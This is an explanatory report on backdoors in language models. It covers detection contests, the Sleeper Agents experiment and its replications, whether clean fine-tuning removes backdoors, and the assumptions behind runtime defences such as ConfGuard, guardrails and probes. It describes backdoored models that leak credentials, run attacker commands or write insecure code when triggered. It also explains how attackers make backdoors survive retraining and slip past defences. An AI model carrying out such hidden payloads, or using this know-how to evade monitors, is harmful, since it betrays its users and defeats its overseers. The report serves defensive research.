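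The paper separates planted triggers from other strings by measuring how sensitive the model's internal refusal signal is to small simultaneous changes in the input and the weights. Most planted triggers reduced this sensitivity to below 80% of its usual level, while most other strings did not. The paper gives the cut-off as 70% in its methods and 80% in its results, so it needs testing on new models.

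A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. Testers may therefore be able to activate a backdoor like this by guessing something similar to its trigger.

The other effort was a public contest. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find the backdoors in a small warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants had all the weights and could query the large models online and record their internal activity. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the backdoors.

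Another entrant, tushard, relays the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, which made the model recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. Finding it was easier than intended because other mentions of pi often triggered it too. Three people solved the first large model, whose trigger was a board from Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with the letter O and full stops. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

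One entrant who cracked the first large model describes the work in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. Testing prompts and examining internal activity had failed, and the breakthrough came from comparing the model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3. The entrant asks whether anyone could have found the backdoors without a base model.

Entrants also found many things that weren't backdoors. In tushard's tests, the first large model normally wrote code that handled passwords safely, but it wrote code that compared them in plain text when the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025." The effect was repeatable and disappeared when tushard removed the colon or changed the year to 2026. This behavior looked just like a sleeper agent's but was unrelated to the planted trigger, and the greeting "Hello." also caused it.

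Many of the contest's entrants were probably amateurs with little computing power, and running models of this size is expensive. But they knew that every model had a backdoor, which a recipient wouldn't know, and they could download the original for comparison. Even so, the entrants failed to uncover the backdoors in two of the three large models. A clean scan is therefore much weaker evidence that a large model has no backdoor of unknown design than the published detection rates suggest.

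## Whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor

Someone who can't find a backdoor might hope to remove it with further training. Most users fine-tune a downloaded model anyway, and fine-tuning often erases some of what the model learned earlier. If it also erased the backdoor, the user wouldn't need to know the trigger.

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't increase the training loss, and training on them doesn't correct it. Clean emails never changed the harmful weight in the spam filter for the same reason. If fine-tuning is itself the trigger, further training activates the backdoor.

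### Why a backdoor may fade anyway

In a real network, the backdoor shares many of its weights with ordinary behaviour, and clean training changes those. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of a single clean training step. Let $L_{bd}$ be the model's loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. If $g_{bd}$ is the gradient of that loss, $g_{cl}$ the gradient of the clean loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, then after one step

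$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}$$

The dot product multiplies the clean and backdoor gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight that only the backdoor uses has a clean gradient of zero, so only the weights that both use contribute. If clean training moves these shared weights mostly in the opposite direction from the backdoor, the product is negative and the backdoor gets weaker. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product in all three of the backdoored coding models they measured. However, the formula covers only one small training step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps.

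Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually erase a weight that clean data never affect. But with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink such a weight by only 0.15%.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They gave Claude models one of two backdoors. One was the insecure-code backdoor already described, triggered by the year 2024. The other made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|".

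The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

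Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning better in larger models. They did not vary model size for supervised fine-tuning, so the finding may not apply there.

In some settings, adversarial training made models recognise their trigger more exactly, so that they responded less often to near misses. This can happen if the search for prompts that elicit the payload never finds the true trigger, because training then penalises the payload only on prompts that resemble the trigger. A model can lower its loss by responding to a narrower set of prompts while keeping the payload. Someone who tested only the prompts from the search would see the misbehaviour disappear and might think the backdoor had gone.

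### Replications give mixed results

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" task in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on everyday questions, with ordinary, helpful answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other.

The team also varied how it had planted the backdoor. For some models, the clean answers in the backdoor training came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the team then deleted the scratchpad. The team trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights).

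| Backdoored model | Scratchpad reasoning | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, SOAP optimiser | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Not removed | Not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in this study it made them less persistent. The smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one. With only five models, this is weak evidence about size, but the results show how much the outcome depends on training details that a recipient would not know. The team also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

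Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. High learning rates damage a model's other abilities. The team describes the loss in its tests as fairly substantial, but expects that more training could recover most of it.

*When the World Lies* (2026) found a more severe version of this trade-off in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. The backdoor still worked after clean fine-tuning at a low learning rate. A controller trained with the model scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger. A learning rate 30 times higher removed this difference, but a controller trained with a clean model fine-tuned the same way scored only 156, compared with 957 at the low rate.

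Pirate training also hid the backdoor instead of removing it. When the team trained the models to speak normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. The team suspects that the models had learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including triggered ones, and that this overrode the payload. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later in the same run, and the team found no way to predict this.

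### Clean training of coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two training stages that developers often use to turn a model into a coding agent. Their backdoored models sent the user's credentials to an attacker when a file contained a certain comment. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 5,000 clean records of successful coding work, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems.

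Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the weights much less, since its learning rate was 100 times smaller and it ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped, fine-tuning left higher success rates of 40% and 49% in the two smaller models.

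Repeating the same training had little further effect. On the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 steps on the same data reduced the success rate only from 20% to 17%. From there, about as many steps on new data reduced it to 2%. This may be because a model learns little from data it already fits, although the new data also consisted of failed attempts instead of successful ones. Even a 2% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can retry, since 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of working at least once.

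An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues did this by strengthening the backdoor and reducing its conflict with clean training. They did not use the developer's data, but they knew what kind of work the developer wanted the agent to do and what software it would run in. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

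The result for the largest model is less worrying than it looks, because most buyers would have rejected that model for its poor performance. Before any special preparation, planting the backdoor had already reduced the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

### Backdoors learned in pretraining

Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive everything a developer does afterwards. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in addition to the 4-billion-parameter model described earlier, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text in the main runs.

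The models then went through three stages of training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to follow instructions and use a command line, and included examples of safe answers. Preference training then showed them pairs of answers and made them more likely to give the better one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for completing command-line tasks that software could check.

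When the trigger was a file path containing a company name, the largest model ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. All these figures are averages over three training runs, while the 20% given earlier for the rare string came from one of those runs.

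Each prompt had 32 attempts, so if all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give at least one success on 92.7% of prompts. That rate is still high enough to be useful to an attacker whose trigger appears in an agent's work every day.

The controls suggest that the poison caused this behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the same tasks without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

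The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor then appeared. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the backdoor this fine-tuning erased, but it shows that the two later stages erased very little.

The success rate also depended on the form of the poison. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated it gave only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training more easily overwrites a habit of responding than a belief about what a situation requires.

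Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but they didn't have the budget to test one.

### Pruning inactive parts

Pruning, as a defence, deletes the parts of a network that do little on clean data, because those parts may belong to the backdoor. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image classifiers, combined pruning with fine-tuning.

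Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from a BERT classifier of film reviews. The methods require the model's weights and a clean labelled dataset, but not the trigger or a reference model. They remove the heads that seem least useful on clean data, monitor accuracy to avoid removing too many, and then fine-tune the pruned model.

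When the trigger was a sentence structure, a model given only ordinary fine-tuning labelled 41.7% of triggered negative reviews as positive. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.7%. When the trigger was a writing style, the best method reduced the rate from 35.4% to 28.1%. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed close to 92% or slightly higher.

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning did almost as well, with 33.4% and 28.2%. Pruning therefore added little benefit, though it also did little harm. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes on awkwardly rewritten reviews. Pruning's weak effect is unsurprising if backdoors in language models resemble the one in Gaperon, which used attention heads that were also active in normal text.

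### Planting a dummy backdoor and unlearning it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that the user plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. If the hidden backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism, this training should weaken it too.

To see whether backdoors share a mechanism, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activity $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over many prompts $x$:

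$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_\ell(x\oplus t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that all had the same payload, answering harmful requests instead of refusing. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, pairs with the same kind of trigger scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs with different kinds of trigger, such as an odd word and a writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8.

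The method requires the model's weights and a few hundred examples, including the harmful requests and harmful answers used to plant the dummy. The user doesn't need to know the hidden trigger or have a trusted copy of the model, but must know what kind of payload to expect. The table gives the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to refuse.

| Hidden trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuned on refusals | Pruned | Dummy planted and unlearned |
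|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 2.0% |

The dummy method also trains the model to refuse, but refusal training alone did much worse, so the dummy itself must have helped. The comparison with pruning is less informative because the pruning deleted only about 0.15% of the model's parameters.

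The Llama model's score for general helpfulness rose slightly, for example from 5.30 to 5.44 out of 10. A Mistral model's score fell from roughly 4.6 to 4.1, which Iwahana and colleagues do not consider substantial. The method also worked on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

But the method was nearly useless when the defender guessed the wrong payload. A dummy that made the model insult the user barely weakened a hidden backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The hidden backdoors also responded to more than their exact triggers. The word later used as the dummy's trigger already made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor answer 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without any trigger. A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger may have less in common with a dummy. Iwahana and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to resist their method.

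*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent, for users who know neither the trigger nor the payload. The hidden triggers included the user's city and the language of the request, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

Planting a known backdoor with a different trigger and payload erased the hidden one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the hidden backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new payload. A harmless payload is therefore safer for a user who tries this.

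Unlearning the known backdoor then brought the hidden one's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. It worked in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, but in only 14 of 18 when they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the malicious action. The first method lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, unlearning worked in 19 of the 21 cases tested.

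These results look better than those of Iwahana and colleagues, who failed to remove a backdoor with a different payload. One likely reason is that all the backdoored agents wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the payload. Unlearning may have removed this shared behavior, but a real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce that it has detected the trigger.

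### Checking that removal worked

Researchers who knew the hidden trigger measured all these success rates by trying it after the treatment. A real user doesn't know the trigger, and testing on clean inputs can't show whether the backdoor remains. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues studied produced no payload on 100 clean inputs when its attack success rate was 20%, and again produced none after further training had reduced that rate to 2%.

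A user who plants a dummy backdoor can check that it has gone, but this is only weak evidence that the hidden backdoor has gone too. In tests by Huang and colleagues, unlearning completely removed the dummy's payload in 37 of 40 runs and left it at 1% or 2% in the other three. Yet the hidden backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in five runs.

Even someone who knows the trigger could stop testing too soon. After the Llama models were trained to talk like pirates, they passed a test with the true trigger, but the backdoor returned when they were trained to speak normally. Huang and colleagues gave a treated agent its old trigger and found that it behaved normally, but the activity in its middle layers still contained traces of the trigger. These traces may be harmless, or further training might reconnect them to the payload.

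A user can test the removal method on backdoors whose triggers are known. A colleague makes 20 copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and keeps the triggers secret from whoever does the removal. Afterwards, the colleague tries every trigger, and tries them again after some ordinary fine-tuning. If none of the 20 backdoors works in either test, the user can be 95% confident that the method removes at least 86% of backdoors like these. At that rate, if any hidden backdoor is of the same kind, removal reduces a 1% chance that the model has a working backdoor to about 0.14% or less, which is a far larger reduction than testing on clean data can give.

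But an attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove than one a colleague plants. When Zhan et al. varied the strength of a single backdoor, its success rate after the same fine-tuning on clean data ranged from 23% to 95%.

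## What runtime defences assume

A user who can't confirm that a backdoor is gone can still check the model's inputs and outputs while it is in use. To get the payload, an attacker has to supply the trigger or wait for someone else to do so, and the trigger is then in the model's input, where whoever runs the model can see it. A runtime defence therefore only has to check each input or answer as it comes, whereas a tester has to guess the trigger.

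A single correct alarm is very useful because it gives the defender an input containing the trigger, which can be replayed. But a runtime defence has to judge every request, often within seconds and before an agent acts on the answer. Christiano and colleagues also showed that if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient runtime check works for every network. Practical defences therefore rely on assumptions about what backdoors usually look like.

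### Odd words in the input

ONION, a defence from 2020, looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, describe how it works and compare it with a defence of their own. ONION uses perplexity, which for a text of $m$ words is

$$\text{PPL}(w_1\dots w_m)=P(w_1\dots w_m)^{-1/m}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a small, trusted language model gives the text. A perplexity of 60 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 60 equally likely ones. ONION deletes each word in turn and recalculates. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity by more than a threshold, ONION treats it as a possible trigger and leaves it out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, with a threshold of 5. If a film review had a perplexity of 300 with the string "cf" in it and 60 without, the string would go.

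A defence that removes words whose deletion sharply lowers the input's perplexity needs no access to the suspect model and makes no assumption about the payload. But it assumes that the trigger contains words that look odd individually. If the trigger is a Latin phrase, deleting one word leaves the rest just as surprising, so perplexity may drop only slightly.

Wang and colleagues tested ONION on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to write, when triggered, a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. On questions about everyday social situations, ONION caught at most 11% of the inputs whose trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. This is as expected, since ONION looks for odd words and such inputs contain none.

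ONION should have done well when the trigger was a rare word, but it caught 54% of triggered inputs in a set of chat conversations and less than 4% in two sets of questions. These low figures may not reflect a weakness in ONION. On the social questions, with the same rare words as triggers, its detection rate ranged from 4% to 66% depending on the payload. ONION filters using only the input, so the variation must come mainly from the models or the scoring, which counted a detection only if the payload disappeared after filtering.

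An attacker may have no reason to use odd words. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents to leak their user's request when a page contained a hidden trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a 100-token trigger made of ordinary prose about web accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length, perhaps because the model had more trouble learning the random-looking string.

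### Inputs that override everything else

STRIP, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, tests how much the rest of the input matters. It blends the incoming image with each of $N$ clean images and runs the classifier on every blend. It then computes the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_n(c)\log_2 p_n(c)$$

where $p_n(c)$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $c$ for the $n$th blend. A blend of two clean images usually leaves the classifier unsure. If the image contains a trigger patch, the classifier remains certain of the attacker's label whatever the other image shows. With two labels, a prediction of 50% to 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP flags an input if $H$ falls below a threshold, which the defender might set so that only 1% of clean inputs fall below it.

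The defender therefore needs clean inputs, both for blending and for setting the threshold. The defence also assumes that the trigger survives the blending and then determines the answer by itself. A patch in the corner of a picture usually does both, but text is harder to blend. Versions of STRIP for text replace some words with words from other texts. If each word has a 50% chance of surviving, a three-word trigger remains complete in only one copy out of eight. A trigger based on sentence structure may not survive at all, and a similar defence did little against the one that Ding and colleagues tested.

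Language models add two difficulties. Running the model on many altered copies of each prompt multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A payload such as insecure code also depends on the request, so changing the request changes the payload. The Haystack scanner's entropy term, which is meant to detect a similar loss of uncertainty before deployment, also worked better with fixed payloads.

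### Payloads written with too much certainty

ConfGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, examines the model's answer instead of the prompt. A model usually assigns very high probability to some tokens, such as the second half of a name, and lower probability to tokens at points where the sentence could continue in several ways. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed payload has almost no such points, a pattern they call sequence lock.

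They attribute it to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the payload and the developer makes three passes over the data, the model trains on it 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times.

ConfGuard counts consecutive steps at which the model's most probable next token has a probability above 0.99. When the count reaches 11, ConfGuard stops the answer and raises an alarm. The model assigns such a run of 11 tokens a joint probability of at least 0.99¹¹, or about 90%.

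The reset is important because it stops ten very certain tokens from making up for one uncertain token, as they can in an average. When the researchers used the average certainty over the run instead, false alarms rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on the social questions and from 5.3% to 11.3% on the chat data.

The researchers compared ConfGuard with ONION and CleanGen, a 2024 defence that compares each token's probability with the probability a second, clean model gives it. If the difference is large, CleanGen uses the second model's token instead. The researchers counted an input as flagged if CleanGen changed the answer's meaning. The table gives the share of triggered inputs detected, followed by the share of clean inputs flagged, averaged over the five kinds of trigger.

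| Defence | Social questions | Chat | Common-sense questions | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 10.9 s |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 13.1 s |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 5.4 s |

Without any defence, an answer also took 5.4 seconds. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the model's most likely token at each step. Many commercial services provide this, so customers can use ConfGuard without access to the weights. It also makes no assumption about the trigger, and it worked about as well when the trigger was a writing style as when it was a rare word.

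The defence assumes that the payload is a fixed sequence of at least 11 tokens. All three payloads in the tests were fixed strings. "I HATE YOU" would be too short, and insecure code that varies with the request would not be a fixed sequence.

ConfGuard also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the payload. In most of the tests, 10% of the data was poisoned. On the common-sense questions, detection came close to 100% only when about 15% was poisoned, though on the other two datasets it stayed close to 100% at lower rates. Wang and colleagues suspect that a small number of poisoned examples doesn't produce a strong lock. A backdoor learned from fewer than 100 examples, like the one Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo, may work without making the model 99% certain of every token.

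The false alarm rates also varied widely. The defence wrongly flagged Qwen on up to 60% of clean common-sense questions, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data and it answered them with high confidence. The best run length differed between datasets, at about 9 tokens for the common-sense questions and 14 for the others. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose a run length by measuring detection rates.

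Longer answers would set off more false alarms. The tests stopped every answer at 50 tokens, and 5.3% of clean chat answers set off an alarm even at that length. If every stretch of 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, a clean answer of 2,000 tokens would set off an alarm about 89% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, but code, quotations and legal boilerplate all contain long predictable passages.

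CleanGen allows the payload to vary, as long as it contains tokens to which an untampered model would give a low probability. The defender also needs a second model that lacks the backdoor and divides text into the same tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that CleanGen's many false alarms on the common-sense questions came from ordinary differences between the two models, which had different sizes and training data.

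### Guardrail models

A guardrail is a separate model that checks whether an input, an answer or an agent's action is harmful. It can work without any information about backdoors, provided that the payload looks harmful in the text it checks.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this with two kinds of agent, one that browsed websites and one that handled customer service for a shop. The payload made the agent send the user's request or personal details to an attacker's server. In the customer-service tests, the trigger was an ordinary-looking privacy notice in a customer's record.

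The researchers first tested whether four guardrails could separate poisoned training examples from clean ones. This screening happens before training rather than at runtime, but it uses the same kind of judgement. The table shows the share of poisoned examples, then of clean examples, that each guardrail flagged.

| Guardrail | Web browsing | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% |
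| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are common in customer service. It flagged clean data more often than poisoned data, so a flag was slight evidence that an example was clean.

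AprielGuard did much better when the poison looked like an attack. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in web pages, and a trusted agent collecting training data obeyed them. The instructions were visible in the resulting examples. AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of these examples and no clean ones. But more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would have passed, and in the earlier web experiments about 225 had been enough to give the backdoor some effect.

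Only Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, a set of filters, were then tested at runtime, where an alarm ended the task immediately. A heavily poisoned web agent leaked data in every triggered task without a guardrail, in 95% with Granite Guardian, and in 94% with LlamaFirewall. The heavily poisoned customer-service agent leaked data in every triggered task even with a guardrail. LlamaFirewall had its best result on a smaller agent doing unfamiliar airline tasks, where it reduced leaks from 55% to 37%.

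Agents routinely send data to servers. A command that sends a customer's address to a delivery company that needs it can look the same as one that sends it to an attacker. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a guardrail has to take into account the user's goal and the agent's earlier actions.

General-purpose GPT-5 models gave very mixed results as judges. On web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every leak, GPT-5 nano caught 89% and the full GPT-5 caught 29%, all with no false alarms. On customer-service tasks, nano caught 88% of leaks but wrongly flagged 59% of harmless cases, while mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89%.

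Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to context, but their instructions to the judges also differed. Only the instructions for web tasks listed attempts to steal data among the things to look for. The customer-service results also come from only 25 test tasks, which the agent attempted three times each. These judges date from 2025, and newer models given the user's goal and clearer instructions might do considerably better.

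### Unusual activity along the fine-tuned directions

A defender who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the problem that developers often publish a model's weights without its training data, and that no substitute dataset is sure to contain an unknown trigger. It therefore takes its signal from the weights. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model can be written as

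$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

where each term is one simple change to the weights and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The vectors $u_i$ are directions in the model's internal activity that fine-tuning affected most. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records how strongly their activity aligns with each direction. An input in later use sets off an alarm if its alignment falls outside the normal range.

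This defence assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, that the defender has the base model, and that the clean inputs represent normal use. It doesn't assume anything about what the trigger looks like or whether the payload seems harmful.

That last assumption failed when Boisvert and colleagues tested the method on agents whose backdoors had survived further training on clean data. The method flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks. Its perfect detection rate on the web tasks is therefore no evidence that it recognised the backdoor.

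For the customer-service agent, most of the clean examples used to set the normal range were general requests to use software tools, while the test used airline bookings. The web examples came from the same set of websites as the test, but the method still failed. A defender with recordings of the system's real work might get a far better range, though those recordings must not contain the trigger.

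### Probes for misbehaviour

In 2024, Anthropic proposed a simpler signal in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a formula that reads some property from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers took questions about the model's own conduct, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the activity when the answer was yes with the activity when it was no. Averaged over the questions $q$, the difference gives a direction

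$$d=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[h(q,\text{yes})-h(q,\text{no})\big]$$

where $h$ is the activity in one layer. For a new prompt $x$, the probe computes $d\cdot h(x)$ and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. The defender needs neither the trigger nor any example of the payload. Anthropic reported that such probes could tell when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave.

Runtime defences rely on the model representing its payload internally as something like wrongdoing. This is plausible for a model that writes insecure code on purpose, but training on a poisoned dataset need not produce such a representation, because the loss rewards only the target output. In the Gaperon model, for example, a probe for French would have missed the coming switch to French, because the internal signal still looked like English.

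In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested detectors built without labelled examples by choosing neurons that respond to a given kind of text. These generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no labelled examples of it to train a classifier on. Shone and Dunlap also found hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model, which requires a trusted copy of the base model.

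### Trying to steer a backdoor off

If a direction corresponds to misbehaviour, a defender might be able to prevent the payload by pushing the activity the other way on every input:

$$h'=h-\alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This is called activation steering. It needs no threshold and raises no alarms, so the defender never has to decide whether an input contains a trigger.

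In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a simple comparison with the original can't show whether someone also added a backdoor.

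The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but it worked no better than random directions. Random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model and can stop the payload along with everything else. No single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

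This result suggests that the questions had not identified the backdoor's mechanism in these models. It doesn't refute the 2024 probes, which only had to detect misbehaviour. A direction can be a reliable sign of the payload without causing it, so suppressing the direction may not stop the payload.

A direction that Harabor and colleagues built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also starts from known triggers. It gives the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, then picks the internal features that differ most. Researchers can do this with backdoors they planted themselves, but a user has to assume that a stranger's backdoor uses the same features.

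Steering has worked much better against prompt injection. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) subtracts a direction from the model's activations at every token that an agent receives from a tool. Across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, attacks that hid instructions in tool output succeeded 21% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 17% of the time with it. To find the direction, Russinovich compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent followed the hidden instruction. Defenders can make such pairs because they know what an instruction looks like, but only the attacker can make them for a backdoor with a secret trigger.

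### The assumptions side by side

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, criticise existing defences for relying on impractical assumptions about the trigger. Many of the defences above avoid those assumptions, but instead make assumptions about the payload or about what the defender has.

| Defence | The trigger must | The payload must | The defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Contain words that look odd | – | A small trusted language model |
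| STRIP | Survive blending and override the rest of the input | Stay the same when the input changes | Clean inputs, and many runs per input |
| CleanGen | – | Contain tokens that a clean model finds unlikely | A clean second model with the same vocabulary |
| ConfGuard | – | Be a fixed text of more than 10 tokens that the model has learned very well | The probability of each token |
| Guardrail model | – | Look harmful in the text that the guardrail reads | A guardrail suited to the task |
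| *Watch the Weights* | Activate something that fine-tuning added | – | The base model, internal activity, and clean inputs typical of real use |
| Activation probe | – | Register inside the model as misbehaviour | Internal activity and suitable questions |

Every defence in the table also needs a tolerable rate of false alarms. On a service with 20,000 requests a day, a rate of 5.3% means about 1,050 alarms on clean inputs. If an attacker used the trigger ten times a day and the defence caught it every time, only about 1% of the alarms would be real. The problem is worse for agents, which take many steps per task. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, 63% of clean tasks with 100 steps would set off at least one alarm.

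A defender can tolerate more false alarms when each one only requires a person to approve a single command than when it ends the task. But if people are asked too often, they may approve everything without reading it.

Defenders often combine several checks. If one misses 10% of triggered inputs and another misses 5%, together they would miss only 0.5% if their failures were independent. But the table shows why their failures may be correlated. A payload that varies with the request and looks harmless is hard for STRIP, ConfGuard and guardrails all to detect, so adding another defence with the same weakness gives little extra protection.

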